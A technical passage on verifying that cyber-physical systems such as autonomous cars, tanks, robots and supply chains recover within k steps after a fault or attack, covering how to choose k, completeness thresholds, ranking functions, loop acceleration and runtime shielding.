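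A hand calculation shows that the failure at k = 4 with the redefined levels has a different cause. At the lower edge of Safe, a car travelling at 10 m/s has 20 metres more than its stopping distance. If it brakes as hard as it can, each metre it travels also shortens its stopping distance by a metre, so the excess stays at 20. The car returns to Safer once 3v is at most 20. Full braking takes off 0.8 m/s per tick, which leaves 6.8 m/s after four ticks and 6 m/s after five. Since 3 × 6.8 is 20.4 and 3 × 6 is 18, the car needs five ticks. Gentler braking would take longer, so no controller can pass at k = 4, provided that farAway is more than 26.25 metres.

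With gaps of 5, 2 and 1, the car has to slow down until 5v is at most 20, which takes eight ticks of full braking. Here the bound is too small, so a better controller would not help. But checking takes much longer with a larger bound. Between k = 4 and k = 5, the time to find a counterexample in the pedestrian models rose by a factor of about 3.4. If proofs slow down at the same rate, a proof for k = 8 would take almost seven hours.

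### Following another car

For the highway model, Nigam and Talcott tried two ways of defining the levels. One uses time gaps, much like those for the crossing. The other uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a standard formula for the distance at which a car can avoid hitting the one in front. It assumes that the rear car keeps accelerating for a reaction time ρ before it brakes. *Safety enforcement for autonomous vehicles using Asmeta* gives the formula as

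d(ρ) = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2c)

with a minimum of zero. The rear car has speed v, maximum acceleration a and braking rate b, while the front car has speed w and brakes at up to c. Nigam and Talcott print a version that uses negative numbers for braking. With those numbers, the sign of the last term is wrong, so a faster front car would increase the required distance. Anyone copying the formula should correct it.

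RSS alone classes a distance as either sufficient or insufficient, which leaves no room for a recovery. Nigam and Talcott therefore calculate three distances, d(0.1), d(0.2) and d(0.3), for reaction times of one, two and three ticks. The car is Bad below d(0.1), Unsafe between d(0.1) and d(0.2), Safe between d(0.2) and d(0.3), and Safer beyond that. A car in the Safer range can misjudge the risk for two ticks in a row before it breaks the one-tick rule.

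| Levels | Safe controller | k | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time gaps, three settings | gentle | 5 | all fail, 11 to 12 s |
| RSS, front car brakes at up to 5 m/s² | gentle | 2 | fails, 5 s |
| RSS, front car brakes at up to 5 m/s² | gentle | 3 | fails, 81 s |
| RSS, front car brakes at up to 5 m/s² | gentle | 4 | fails, 1,126 s |
| RSS, front car brakes at up to 5 m/s² | full braking | 2 | proved, 38 s |
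| RSS, front car brakes at up to 2 m/s² | gentle | 2 | proved, 43 s |

Against a front car that brakes at 5 m/s², raising k from 2 to 4 made the check more than 200 times slower and didn't change the answer. Each extra tick multiplied the time by about 15, so k = 5 would probably have taken over four hours. Replacing the gentle controller with one that always brakes fully gave a proof at k = 2 in 38 seconds. A car following behind could run into one braking this hard, but the model leaves out that risk because it contains only two cars.

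Nigam and Talcott suggest that the versions with time gaps need a more sophisticated controller. But they tried only k = 5, and half a second may be too short to cross the wider bands in those versions, whatever the controller does. At 30 m/s, a one-second gap is 30 metres, while the Safe band in the RSS version is only about 3.8 metres wide if the rear car can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brake at 8 m/s².

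### Which proofs extend to longer drives

A proof of one recovery covers a whole drive only if the sampling interval is adequate. These are the results for an interval of 0.1 seconds:

| Model | Bad-adequacy | ≺₁-adequacy |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing, original Safer, gaps 3, 2, 1 | yes, 130 s | no answer |
| Crossing, original Safer, gaps 5, 2, 1 | yes, 89 s | yes, 149 s |
| Crossing, redefined Safer, gaps 3, 2, 1 | yes, 172 s | no, 358 s |
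| Crossing, redefined Safer, gaps 5, 2, 1 | yes, 78 s | no, 172 s |
| Following, gaps 3, 2, 1 | no answer | yes, 1,413 s |
| Following, gaps 6, 4, 2 | yes, 51 s | no, 52 s |
| Following, gaps 7, 5, 1 | yes, 55 s | yes, 83 s |
| Following, RSS, front car brakes at up to 8 m/s² | no answer | no answer |
| Following, RSS, front car brakes at up to 5 m/s² | no answer | no answer |
| Following, RSS, front car brakes at up to 2 m/s² | yes, 304 s | yes, 533 s |

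The proof for the crossing with redefined levels and k = 5 extends to drives of any length, because bad-adequacy is sufficient. The proof for a front car that brakes at up to 2 m/s² also extends to drives of any length. The proof for 5 m/s² with full braking shows that the car is back at Safer after two ticks, but it gives no guarantee for later recoveries, because neither adequacy check finished within an hour and so the theorem does not apply.

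The check of bad-adequacy timed out for the following model with gaps of 3, 2 and 1, but this doesn't matter because the stronger condition holds and implies bad-adequacy.

Two results in the row for gaps of 6, 4 and 2 can't both be right as the conditions are defined. Nigam and Talcott report that ≺₁-adequacy fails there for a car that is at Safe in two successive samples. Unsafe and Safer are both neighbours of Safe, so the car must have visited Bad in between, which is also their explanation. But bad-adequacy rules out such a visit, and the same row lists bad-adequacy as holding. The recovery check fails for this model anyway, so no proof depends on either result.

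### Related work on longer runs

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, use a theorem prover to show that a car with a neural network controller avoids collisions on a highway for a trip of any length. Their proof has no recovery bound, and it allows the reaction time to vary, whereas Nigam and Talcott fix the interval at 0.1 seconds. Nigam and Talcott describe proofs in KeYmaera X as interactive, so a person has to guide them. Their own method runs without guidance once someone has written the model, and it returns a concrete counterexample when the claim fails. Avoiding collisions also does not imply recovery, because a car that never collides may still spend most of its time at Unsafe.

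Talcott also co-wrote the 2024 paper by Ban Kirigin and colleagues on time-bounded resilience. Unlike the systems in that paper, the car does not replan, because its safe controller follows the same rule throughout. In the 2024 model, time advances in whole units and actions are instantaneous, so there is no need to check what happens between two samples.

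## Choosing and justifying k

The car approaching the pedestrian crossing failed its check with four ticks and passed with five, so it can recover within half a second. Whether that is soon enough depends on what goes wrong if the car takes longer.

A recovery check compares two numbers that people often confuse. The recovery bound k is a requirement, the largest number of steps that the people responsible can accept for a recovery. The minimal recovery bound k_min is the number of steps the system actually needs to recover from the worst reachable bad state. The system passes if k_min is no larger than k.

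### From time to harm to a number of steps

Suppose that a tank overflows 30 seconds after its outlet blocks. The sensors need 4 seconds to detect the blockage, and one step of the model stands for 2 seconds. That leaves 26 seconds for the recovery, so k = 13. The general rule, rounded down to a whole number, is:

k = (time to harm − detection time − response time) / step length

Response time is the delay between the alarm and the first effect of the recovery, such as the time a valve takes to close. If the valve needs 3 seconds, only 23 seconds remain and k falls to 11. The engineer should subtract this delay only if the model leaves it out. A model in which the valve closes over several steps already includes it.

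With k = 13, the last step ends just as the tank overflows, so an engineer who wants a reserve has to subtract it too.

The time to harm also depends on the system's state when the fault occurs. A nearly full tank overflows sooner than a half-empty one, so a single k must be based on the shortest time to harm from any bad state, which can be needlessly strict for the others. One remedy is to choose a separate k for each group of bad states. Another is to include the water level in the model and make overflow a forbidden state. The solver then rejects every recovery that lets the tank overflow, whatever the starting level, and k only has to account for harm that the model leaves out, such as a downstream boiler running dry.

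### Recoveries that start too late

An undetected attacker can shorten the time to harm. Abbas, Wang and Xu (2026), in *RISK*, audited industrial control systems for this weakness. They call a state "too late to recover" if the plant's own recovery procedure, started when the alarm goes off, cannot finish within its specified time without violating a safety limit.

One example is a water tank that normally stands at level 80, sounds an alarm at 90 and overflows at 100. An attacker gradually increases the inflow and reduces the drainage while the level is still below 90, then opens the inlet fully just before the alarm. The water then rises by about 1.5 units per second, and the inlet valve takes 3 seconds to close.

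The tank overflows because the control system checks for alarms and responds only at fixed intervals, and the level has reached 96 by the time the recovery starts. At 1.5 units per second, the remaining four units fill in 2.7 seconds, before the valve has closed, and the level reaches 100.5. A calculation from the alarm level alone would miss this, because the ten units left at that point take 6.7 seconds to fill, more than twice as long as the valve needs. In normal operation, the level peaks at about 95 after an alarm and then falls, so the procedure would appear to work from the plant's records.

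Abbas and colleagues used the language model GPT-4 to propose which variables an attack should change, when and by how much. Their tool discarded proposals that broke the plant's configured limits and ran the others on a virtual copy of the controller. They confirmed the results on three testbeds with real controllers. The attacker lost access as soon as the system detected the attack, and a program carried out the recovery.

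| Testbed | Attacks tested | Too late to recover | Median time left at detection | Still too late after improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miniature factory | 188 | 137 | 5 s | 38 |
| Chemical plant | 171 | 132 | 18 s | 39 |
| Water treatment | 158 | 123 | 7 s | 34 |

Of the 517 attacks, 392 (76 per cent) left too little margin. The search was designed to find such attacks, so this rate does not measure how vulnerable the plants are to attacks in general. Two existing attack generators, which don't aim at recovery, produced such attacks only 7 and 8 per cent of the time.

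Abbas and colleagues chose standard improvements, such as earlier alarms and additional recovery actions, without reference to the attacks. These improvements reduced failures from 392 to 111. Adding a research-grade attack detector to the original plants helped less. One detector caught 28 per cent of the 392 attacks in time, and another caught 20 per cent.

A longer deadline would not fix all of these failures, because in 170 of the 392 cases the recovery itself caused a new violation. In the chemical plant, for example, operators cool an overheating reactor and vent its gases to a scrubber, which neutralises them. If the attacker has already driven the process close to its limits, the extra gas can overload the scrubber and escape untreated. A formal check would catch this only if its forbidden states included the release of gas.

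Abbas and colleagues also studied the steam boiler of a working fertiliser plant in an offline simulation, using its control program and 12 days of records. The simulated attacker raised the burner from 60 to 80 per cent, which slowly lowered the water level, and began to close the feedwater valve just before the alarm. The recovery procedure ran as specified, but the level kept falling until the protection system shut the boiler down. They count this as a failed recovery because the procedure was meant to keep the boiler running, though the same run would count as a success if the safe set included an emergency shutdown. The plant's engineers confirmed the problem and revised their guidance to add earlier intervention and checks that the valves respond.

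The bad states in a k-step check should therefore include every state in which the alarm can go off, even those that only an attacker would bring about. The audit tests a sample of these states and, as Abbas and colleagues acknowledge, can miss failures. A solver can cover all the states if the model is accurate enough.

### Several recoveries that share one margin

When several parts of a system can fail together, each part's deadline depends on the others. Badr and Al Maruf (2025), in *A Scalable Design Approach to Resilient Architectures for Interconnected Cyber-Physical Systems*, derive a condition for this case. They measure the distance from danger with a function h, which is zero at the safety limit, and assume that h is at least c before an attack. Let rᵢ be the fastest rate at which an attacker who controls subsystem i can reduce h, and let Tᵢ be the time that subsystem takes to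 recover. The system stays safe if

r₁T₁ + r₂T₂ + … + r_N T_N ≤ c

The condition covers attacks in any order and with any overlap, because each subsystem can reduce h only while the attacker controls it. The proof assumes that the normal controllers never reduce h once it has fallen below c, and that the attacker takes over each subsystem at most once per round of attacks. Before the next round, the controllers need enough time to restore the full margin.

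Badr and Al Maruf's example is a building with three heated rooms whose average temperature must stay between 15 and 20 degrees, with c = 5. The fastest rates they list are about 409, 395 and 24 per second, so the rooms, considered separately, could take up to 0.0122, 0.0127 and 0.205 seconds to recover. (The model's time scale is unrealistic for heating, but this doesn't affect the argument.) In one simulation, the rooms took 0.0116, 0.0116 and 0.140 seconds. An engineer who gave each room the full margin would have approved this design, because each room recovered within its own limit. However, a simultaneous attack on all three rooms pushed the average temperature out of the safe range. The sum on the left of the condition is 12.7, far more than 5.

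A single worst-case rate can be too pessimistic, because the rate changes as h falls. Badr and Al Maruf therefore also divide the margin into eight bands, each with its own rate. For recovery times of 0.0092, 0.0092 and 0.1009 seconds, they report losses of 1.80, 1.80 and 1.25, which would leave 0.15 of the margin. However, their definition applies the fastest rates first, which gives losses of about 3.1, 2.9 and 2.3, a total of 8.3. The published figures instead roughly match a calculation that applies the slowest rates first. The building stayed within its range in the three attacks they simulated with these times, but the condition does not guarantee that it always will. Halving all three times would satisfy even the simpler condition, with a total loss of 4.92.

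Dividing each Tᵢ by the step length gives a separate k for each subsystem. The designer can choose how to split the margin among them, for instance by allowing slow recovery where it does little damage.

### Computing k_min backwards from the safe set

An engineer could look for k_min by running the recovery query with k = 0, 1, 2 and so on until it passes. If the system can't recover, this search never ends. Özkan and Würdemann's algorithm adds a test that detects this case. It works backwards from S, and I_k stands for the set of states that can reach S in at most k steps:

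1. Start with k = 0 and I₀ = S.
2. If I_k contains every reachable bad state, stop. The current k is k_min.
3. Otherwise, form I_{k+1} from S and all the states that can enter I_k in one step.
4. If I_{k+1} equals I_k, stop. No k is large enough.
5. Otherwise, increase k by one and go back to step 2.

For the pump that can seize, I₀ contains Normal, I₁ adds Cooling and I₂ adds Hot. I₃ equals I₂ and lacks Seized, so no k works. Without the step from Hot to Seized, the pump can't reach Seized, and the algorithm stops at k = 2.

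The algorithm always stops on a finite system, because the sets can't grow forever, but it may not stop on an infinite one. The drained tank discussed earlier can recover within k steps from any level up to 2 + 3k, so if it had no maximum level, the sets would keep growing without ever covering all the bad states.

Özkan and Würdemann avoid this problem by restricting the kind of system. Its states must have an order in which a larger state can always match a smaller one, step for step. In the supply chain, for example, a company with more stock can do everything a company with less stock can. S must remain satisfied when the state grows, and the bad states must include every state smaller than a bad one. A short list of smallest members then describes each infinite set I_k, and a theorem about such orders guarantees that the sets eventually stop growing. The algorithm also needs the smallest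 reachable states as input, because without them no algorithm can find k_min for every system of this kind.

The supply chain has ten smallest states that can follow a purchase or an accident. Written as the stock in the warehouse, shop 1 and shop 2, they are (1,1,1), (5,0,0), (0,3,0), (0,0,3), (1,2,0), (1,0,2), (0,2,1), (0,1,2), (3,1,0) and (3,0,1). The table compares them with the smallest stocks from which the company can recover.

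| k | Smallest stocks that can recover | Covered, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1,1,1) | 1 |
| 1 | (1,1,1), (2,0,1), (2,1,0) | 3 |
| 2 | (0,1,1), (2,0,1), (2,1,0), (3,0,0) | 6 |
| 3 to 5 | (0,1,1), (1,0,1), (1,1,0), (3,0,0) | 8 |
| 6 | as for 3 to 5, with (0,2,0) and (0,0,2) | 10 |

The last two states to be covered are (0,3,0) and (0,0,3), in which the warehouse and one shop are empty. The company needs five steps to produce two items, move both to the warehouse and send one to the empty shop. The sixth step is probably a purchase from the other shop, which would explain why that shop needs at least two items.

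The table doesn't change between k = 3 and k = 5, so an engineer who tried these values in turn might wrongly conclude that the last two states can never recover. The algorithm avoids this mistake because step 4 compares the complete sets, which were still growing. These sets also contain states that follow the company's own moves.

The hand-made 17-step plan is correct, but it gives only an upper bound on k_min. It starts by producing six items regardless of stock, and allows for losing three of them in an accident. If the shops could tolerate a shortage lasting ten steps, a manager who relied on this plan would reject a supply chain that can recover within ten steps.

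The second example is a game between a builder and an opponent who deletes connections. The builder wants a two-arrow path in each direction between two fixed points. In one turn, the builder can add a new midpoint with its arrows, duplicate or reverse an arrow, or merge two midpoints. The smallest bad state has no arrows, and every other bad state contains it, so it is enough to find the first set that includes this state. It is in I₁₃ but not in I₁₂, so k_min is 13. Because the players take turns, these 13 steps include six moves by the opponent, and a determined opponent could delay the builder for longer.

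If the reachable states are only partly known, the algorithm can still compute the lower and upper estimates of k_min described earlier. For the upper estimate, Özkan and Würdemann let the system start from any state at least as large as the actual starting state, and apply the rules in reverse to find every state it could then reach. This works for the supply chain because each of its rules has an exact inverse.

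A rough estimate is often enough to decide whether a system meets its deadline of k steps. The system passes if the upper estimate is no larger than k, and fails if the lower estimate is larger than k. With a lower estimate of 9 steps and an upper estimate of 20, the robot passes for a deadline of 25 steps and fails for a deadline of 8, but a deadline of 15 would require a better estimate.

### Completeness thresholds

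A deadline justifies k, but it doesn't help to choose the search depth n or to decide whether the system can recover at all. Both tasks require a completeness threshold, and the two best known are the diameter and the recurrence diameter.

The diameter is the length of the longest of all the shortest paths between two states. The recurrence diameter is the length of the longest path that never visits a state twice. *Cost Optimal Planning as Satisfiability* (Abdulaziz, 2021) illustrates the difference with four states, each of which leads directly to all the others, so the diameter is 1. A path can also visit all four states in turn, so the recurrence diameter is 3. With b bits, and so 2^b states, connected in the same way, the diameter is still 1, but the recurrence diameter is 2^b − 1, which is 1,048,575 for 20 bits.

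For a claim that some recovery exists, it is enough to set both n and k to the diameter. The search then includes every reachable state because n equals the diameter, so giving k the same value is harmless. A state that fails the check with this k can never reach S.

The recurrence diameter is useful when a fixed controller must recover under every possible disturbance. In the pump example where the controller always starts cooling, warm inlet water can push the pump from Cooling back to Hot. The longest path outside S that repeats no state goes from Hot to Cooling and takes one step. If the pump is still outside S after two steps, it must have visited some state twice. The same disturbances can repeat that loop indefinitely, so a controller that fails at k = 2 fails for every k.

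Finding either number can be harder than the original check. If a file lists every state and transition, finding the diameter takes reasonable time, but finding the recurrence diameter is NP-hard. Engineers usually describe a system more compactly, with variables and rules. In the worst case, the known methods for finding either number must then build the full graph of states and transitions. For the recurrence diameter, their running time can be doubly exponential in the length of the description. Abdulaziz concludes that the recurrence diameter is not a practical threshold for a whole system.

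The recurrence diameter can still be useful for parts of a system. In *Computing Plan-Length Bounds Using Lengths of Longest Paths*, Abdulaziz and Berger (2021) split planning problems into small subsystems, compute their recurrence diameters and combine the results into an upper bound on the diameter of the whole. The diameters of the subsystems can't be combined this way. Many of the resulting bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than earlier ones.

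Some systems have a small diameter however large they grow. Konnov, Lazić and colleagues (2020), in *Survey on Parameterized Verification with Threshold Automata and the Byzantine Model Checker*, give the example of FloodMin, in which computers agree on a value by repeatedly sending one another the smallest value they have seen. Suppose one computer has the value 0 and the others have 1. It crashes while sending its value, so only one other computer receives the 0. That computer crashes in the same way in the next round, and so on. With f crashes, the remaining computers need f + 1 rounds to agree on 0. But the system can reach the same final state in two rounds if most of the crashes happen at once.

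Threshold automata model such algorithms by counting how many computers are in each state, so one proof can cover any number of computers. An SMT solver finds the diameter by testing candidate values until one is large enough. The algorithms that Konnov and colleagues surveyed had diameters between 1 and 8, regardless of the number of computers. The queries contain quantifiers, but the solvers handled them well. The procedure might never finish for other algorithms, because some have no finite diameter.

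FloodMin's diameter of 2 is a valid search depth, since every reachable state can be reached within two rounds, but it shouldn't be used as a deadline for agreement. The diameter is based on the shortest run to each state, in which crashes happen at whatever times keep the run short. A guarantee of agreement must also cover runs in which crashes happen one by one.

*Infinite State Model Checking by Learning Transitive Relations* (Frohn and Giesl, 2025) shortens deep searches by adding shortcuts to the model. If a loop increases a counter by one each time, a shortcut can represent any number of repetitions as a single step. This can make a bounded search conclusive for a system with infinitely many states. In a recovery check, such shortcuts are safe only in the part that looks for bad states, because if the recovery could use them too, a return that takes a thousand steps might count as one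 step.

### Weak reasons for a value of k

People often set k to the largest value the solver can handle. That is a reasonable way to choose the search depth but not the recovery bound, because a larger bound is easier to meet. If the tank must recover within 13 steps to avoid overflowing, a pass with k = 40 doesn't show that it will recover in time. A failure with k = 40 is conclusive, because a system that can't recover within 40 steps can't recover within 13 either.

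Round numbers are also a poor basis for choosing k. A bound of 100 steps means 100 seconds in a model with one-second steps but 10 seconds in a model with 0.1-second steps, and it no longer matches the intended recovery time if someone changes the step length without changing k. The requirement should not be set to a computed k_min either, because every system that can recover within some fixed bound would then pass.

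The choice of k also depends on the size of the model, because recovery time can grow with it. If one technician restarts failed servers one at a time, a model with three servers has a k_min of 3, which is not a useful bound for a data centre with 300. Reinhard (2024), in *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software*, points out that bounded model checkers can usually handle only small inputs, and may miss errors that appear only with larger ones. For simple programs that process arrays, Reinhard finds completeness thresholds for input size, which means that a proof for a few array sizes covers every size.

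### Reporting how the result depends on k

A report that gives only "passed with k = 13" doesn't show whether the system needed 3 steps or all 13. A better report gives the largest k that fails and the smallest k that passes. If these are consecutive, the second is k_min for the states that the check covers. Finding them doesn't require a query for every value, because a check that passes for one k also passes for every larger k. If the solver times out for the values between them, the report can give a range for k_min.

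Suppose the tank's k_min is 11. The deadline depends on the estimate of 4 seconds for detecting the blockage, and the table shows what happens if detection takes longer.

| Detection time | k | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 13 | passes with two steps to spare |
| 8 s | 11 | passes with none to spare |
| 9 s | 10 | fails |

None of these rows needs another solver query, because only the deadline changes. The design depends on the sensors detecting a blockage within 8 seconds, which needs to be confirmed by a test.

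The report should also name the states that fail just below k_min. In the supply chain, eight of the ten smallest states recover within three steps, and only having both an empty warehouse and an empty shop requires six. If six steps are too many, the company could keep a larger reserve in each shop instead of speeding up every delivery.

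## Recoveries longer than k steps, and checks repeated at run time

Unrolling the robot's ten steps of recovery is easy, but unrolling 1,000 steps for another machine would produce a very long formula. An engineer can avoid this by splitting the recovery into stages, by finding a quantity that falls with every step, or by replacing many repeated steps with one formula. Instead of proving in advance that every reachable state can recover, the engineer can also check the next state each time the running system is about to act.

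### Proving a long recovery in stages

Suppose the solver can manage only five steps of recovery. The robot needs ten steps to get home from x = 10, but it passes x = 5 on the way, so the engineer can prove the two halves separately. Let S₁ be the set of states with x ≤ 5 and b ≥ x. The proof consists of two claims:

1. From every state in S₁, the robot can reach S in at most 5 steps.
2. From every reachable bad state, the robot can reach S₁ in at most 5 steps.

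Together, the two claims imply that the robot can always get home within 10 steps. Each claim can be checked with an ordinary recovery query with k = 5. Claim 1 uses S₁ as the set of states that must recover, and claim 2 uses S₁ as the target. Both queries are unsatisfiable for the correct robot. Five moves inward take it from x = 10 to x = 5, and since each move lowers both x and b by one, b stays at least as large as x.

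Longer recoveries need more sets. The engineer chooses S₁, S₂ and so on up to Sₘ, proves that the system can get from each set to the one before it, and checks that Sₘ contains every reachable bad state. The recovery bound is then the sum of the bounds for the stages. Splitting a recovery into stages can greatly reduce the number of sequences to check. For example, the robot has up to 1,024 sequences of ten moves, but only 32 for each stage of five.

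The target in claim 2 must be the same set S₁ that claim 1 starts from. Suppose the engineer proves claim 1 for S₁ as defined above, but leaves the battery condition out of claim 2 and uses only x ≤ 5 as the target. The faulty robot, which can reach x = 11 with only 9 units of charge, then passes both queries if the second allows six steps. It drives from x = 11 to x = 5 and arrives with 3 units left. That state satisfies x ≤ 5 but not b ≥ x, so claim 1 does not apply, and the robot stops two metres from its dock.

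A failed stage doesn't show that recovery is impossible, since S₁ may be a poor choice. The stages can also take more than k_min steps in total, because the fastest route to S may not pass through S₁. For a given k, the best S₁ is the set I_k from Özkan and Würdemann's backward algorithm, which contains every state that can reach S within k steps. If that set is hard to compute, a smaller set will do. Some tools look for intermediate sets automatically. Chatterjee, Goharshady and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Approach for Solving Infinite-state Polynomial Reachability Games*, mention one that uses interpolation, a logical technique, to split a game into easier sub-games.

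For some infinite-state systems, no finite number of stages is enough. *Solving Infinite-State Games via Acceleration (Full Version)* (2023) gives an example in which the system wins once x is at most 42. In each round, the environment supplies a whole number, and the system can add it to x or subtract it. If the number isn't zero, the system can lower x by at least one. Working backwards from the goal therefore gives x ≤ 42, x ≤ 43, x ≤ 44 and so on. Each stage adds only one more value, so the calculation never finishes, even though a person can see that the system wins from every starting value.

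### Ranking functions

What a person sees in that example is that x keeps falling. A ranking function turns this observation into a proof. It assigns a number f(s) to each state, and the engineer has to show that, from every reachable state outside S:

- f(s) is at least 0
- some step leads either into S or to a state where f is lower by at least 1.

Since f cannot fall below 0, the system reaches S after a limited number of steps. If f takes only whole-number values and is 0 only in S, the system reaches S from a state s in at most f(s) steps.

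For the robot, f can be x. The outer part of the query uses the invariant 0 ≤ x ≤ b and x + b ≤ 20, and the solver searches for a state with x ≥ 1 from which no step both lowers x by one and preserves the invariant. No such state exists, because b ≥ x ≥ 1 means the battery holds at least one unit, so the robot can move inward, and the invariant still holds afterwards. The invariant also implies x ≤ 10, so recovery takes at most 10 steps.

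This query contains only one step, however long the recovery is. If the battery held 2,000 units instead of 20, the robot could travel 1,000 metres from its dock and would need 1,000 steps to return, but only one number in the query would change.

The battery charge b is also a ranking function. Every move outside the dock uses one unit of charge, whichever direction the robot takes, and the correct robot never runs out before it reaches the dock. Every run therefore returns to the dock within 19 steps of any bad state. This bound is looser than 10, but the claim is stronger because it holds even if nobody steers the robot toward the dock.

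The proof fails if some state has no suitable step. For the faulty robot, the solver returns x = 2 with b = 0, where the robot can't move. This state is more informative than a failed k-step query because it shows where the recovery gets stuck. A failure can also mean that the invariant is too loose or that the engineer picked the wrong f. The minimum decrease matters when f is not a whole number. For example, if a drain removes half the remaining water each step, the level always falls but never reaches zero.

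Chatterjee and colleagues extend ranking functions to games in which an opponent makes some of the moves. At least one move must lower the ranking function f by 1 or more on the system's turns, and every move must do so on the opponent's turns. They require this only where f is at least 0, so f also marks the states from which the system can win. The starting state must be one of them. The proof also supplies the system's strategy of always choosing a move that lowers f by at least 1.

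They also give a game that the system always wins but that has no such f. The opponent picks any number x, and the system then lowers x by 1 per step until it is negative. A ranking function would have to give the starting state a value at least as large as the number of steps that follow, but the opponent can always pick a larger x. The queue with an unlimited backlog has the same problem. This limitation doesn't matter for k-step recovery, because no k works for such a system.

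Chatterjee and colleagues' tool searches for f automatically when polynomials describe the moves and the target. They tested it on a game with five buckets in a circle. In each round, a stepmother pours in one litre, divided as she likes, and Cinderella then empties two neighbouring buckets. The stepmother wants one bucket to overflow and can force this whenever each bucket's capacity is below 2 litres. An earlier method that lengthened the game step by step proved this for capacities up to 1.7 litres. Their tool found a single proof that covers every capacity below 2 litres.

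A single falling number can be hard to find, for example when a system must let x rise each time it lowers y. Engineers then compare the pairs (y, x) in dictionary order, with y first. *Modular Attractor Acceleration in Infinite-State Games (Full Version)* (2026) uses arguments of this kind. Such arguments prove that the system eventually recovers, but they give no bound k on the number of steps unless something also limits how far x can rise.

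### Replacing repeated steps with a shortcut

Acceleration keeps the unrolled formula but lets some of its steps cover many loop iterations. Frohn and Giesl (2024), in *Integrating Loop Acceleration into Bounded Model Checking*, give the example of a program with two nested loops. The inner loop raises x by one until x reaches 100. The outer loop then resets x to 0 and raises y by one. Ordinary bounded model checking has to unroll 10,100 steps to find out whether y can reach 100.

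Their tool, LoAT, notices that the inner loop is repeating and replaces n repetitions with one formula:

n > 0 ∧ x + n ≤ 100 ∧ x′ = x + n ∧ y′ = y

Here x′ and y′ are the values of x and y after n repetitions. The loop requires x to be below 100 before every repetition. Since x never decreases during the loop, it is enough to check this before the last repetition, when its value is x + n − 1. LoAT then accelerates the outer loop in the same way and reaches y = 100 with a search depth of 7.

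For the robot, n moves towards the dock become

1 ≤ n ≤ x ∧ n ≤ b ∧ x′ = x − n

with b′ = 20 if the robot has arrived and b′ = b − n otherwise. A recovery from any distance now takes one step of the formula. To keep the deadline meaningful, the engineer can use the number n that the shortcut already contains and require n ≤ k. When shortcuts contain other shortcuts, n is no longer enough. In Frohn and Giesl's outer loop, it counts the increases in y, each of which takes about a hundred steps. The engineer can add a variable to the model that goes up by one with every original step, and accelerate it along with the others.

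The engineer has to prove that the shortcut matches the steps it replaces. Without the condition n ≤ b, the shortcut would let the faulty robot drive home from x = 11 on 9 units of charge. A shortcut can also skip a forbidden state. If the robot must never stop on a wet patch at x = 4, a single step from x = 8 to x = 0 hides the violation unless the shortcut's condition rules out that step. Whether an inexact shortcut is acceptable depends on which part of the query uses it.

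| Shortcut | Used to look for bad states | Used for the recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some real runs | can miss a bad state | a pass is sound, but a failure may be false |
| Adds runs that do not exist | a pass is sound, but a failure may be false | can pass a system that does not recover |

Frohn and Giesl allow shortcuts that leave out some runs because they mainly want to find errors, and every error found through such a shortcut is real. They contrast this with transition power abstraction, whose summaries cover 2, 4, 8 and more steps at a time but may include runs the system cannot perform.

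In tests on integer problems from a 2023 solver competition, with five minutes for each, LoAT found errors in significantly more systems when it used shortcuts than when it didn't. The runs leading to these errors were never longer than those from ordinary unrolling, and some were shorter by orders of magnitude. Each error could also be found by at least one other tool or setting in the comparison, so the gain was in versatility.

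Shortcuts help less with proving that no error exists. The basic version produced fewer such proofs than ordinary unrolling, because accelerated loops can contain products of variables, which are harder for the solver. An improved version stops the solver from unrolling a loop once a shortcut for that loop is available. This version produced several proofs that no other tool in the comparison found, but the method is valid only if the shortcuts are exact. LoAT handled only integers, discarded shortcuts that were not polynomials, and could run forever on a system without errors.

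### Checking the next state while the system runs

All of these proofs have to cover every reachable bad state before the system starts. This can be impossible for a robot that will work among unmapped obstacles, or for a controller that is still learning. A check at run time has to cover only the state the system is about to enter.

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, combines a learned controller, which may do anything, with a backup controller that can bring the system to an invariant set and keep it there. The learned controller of a walking robot might make it run as fast as possible, while the backup brings it to a halt and keeps it upright. Before each action, the shield does the following:

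1. It predicts the state that the learned controller's action would produce.
2. It simulates the backup controller from that state for a fixed number of steps.
3. If the simulation enters the invariant set without first entering a forbidden state, the learned controller acts.
4. Otherwise, the backup controller acts for one step, and the shield starts again.

Bastani's number of steps, N, corresponds to the recovery bound k, and the invariant set corresponds to S. His program examines N states, including the predicted one, so N = 100 allows 99 moves by the backup. In this literature, "safe" means only "not forbidden", so a running robot is safe but has not recovered.

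In the charging robot example, suppose a learned controller chooses the moves and ignores the rule b ≥ x + 2, while the backup drives home and waits at the dock. A move outward leads to x + 1 with b − 1 units of charge. The backup can get home from there if x + 1 ≤ b − 1, which is the same as b ≥ x + 2, so the shield enforces the original rule without anyone having written it down. The shield also requires x + 1 ≤ k, so with k = 5 the robot never goes further than five metres. With k = 10 or more, this limit has no effect. The robot never gets stranded with any of these values, so k affects only how far from the dock it can go.

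### From a bounded check to lasting safety

The shield checks only k steps ahead, but it can keep the system safe indefinitely. A state is recoverable if the backup can bring the system from there to the invariant set within k steps without entering a forbidden state. Bastani proves by induction that the system is always in a recoverable state.

The system starts in the invariant set, so its first state is recoverable. If the current state is recoverable, the next one is too, whichever controller acts. When the learned controller acts, the shield has already confirmed that the next state is recoverable. When the backup acts outside the invariant set, the system moves one step along a known recovery path, and the rest of that path is shorter. When the backup acts inside the invariant set, it keeps the system there. By induction, every state the system reaches is recoverable. Since no recoverable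 state is forbidden, the system never enters a forbidden state.

A failed check is therefore harmless, because it means only that the system should continue with a recovery it already has. Bastani points out that a check that runs out of time is harmless too. A timeout in a design-time proof leaves the question open, but here the backup takes over for a step.

The induction depends on several assumptions:

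**The model must be correct.** Bastani assumes known, deterministic behaviour and accurate sensors. If the charging robot's battery has aged since the model was written, the invariant set does not account for this, and the backup may run out of charge on a path that worked in simulation.

The target must be invariant. For a pole balanced on a moving cart, the target must include limits on speed as well as the upright position, because a pole that swings through upright at speed falls over on the other side. Someone also has to prove that the backup keeps the system inside the target.

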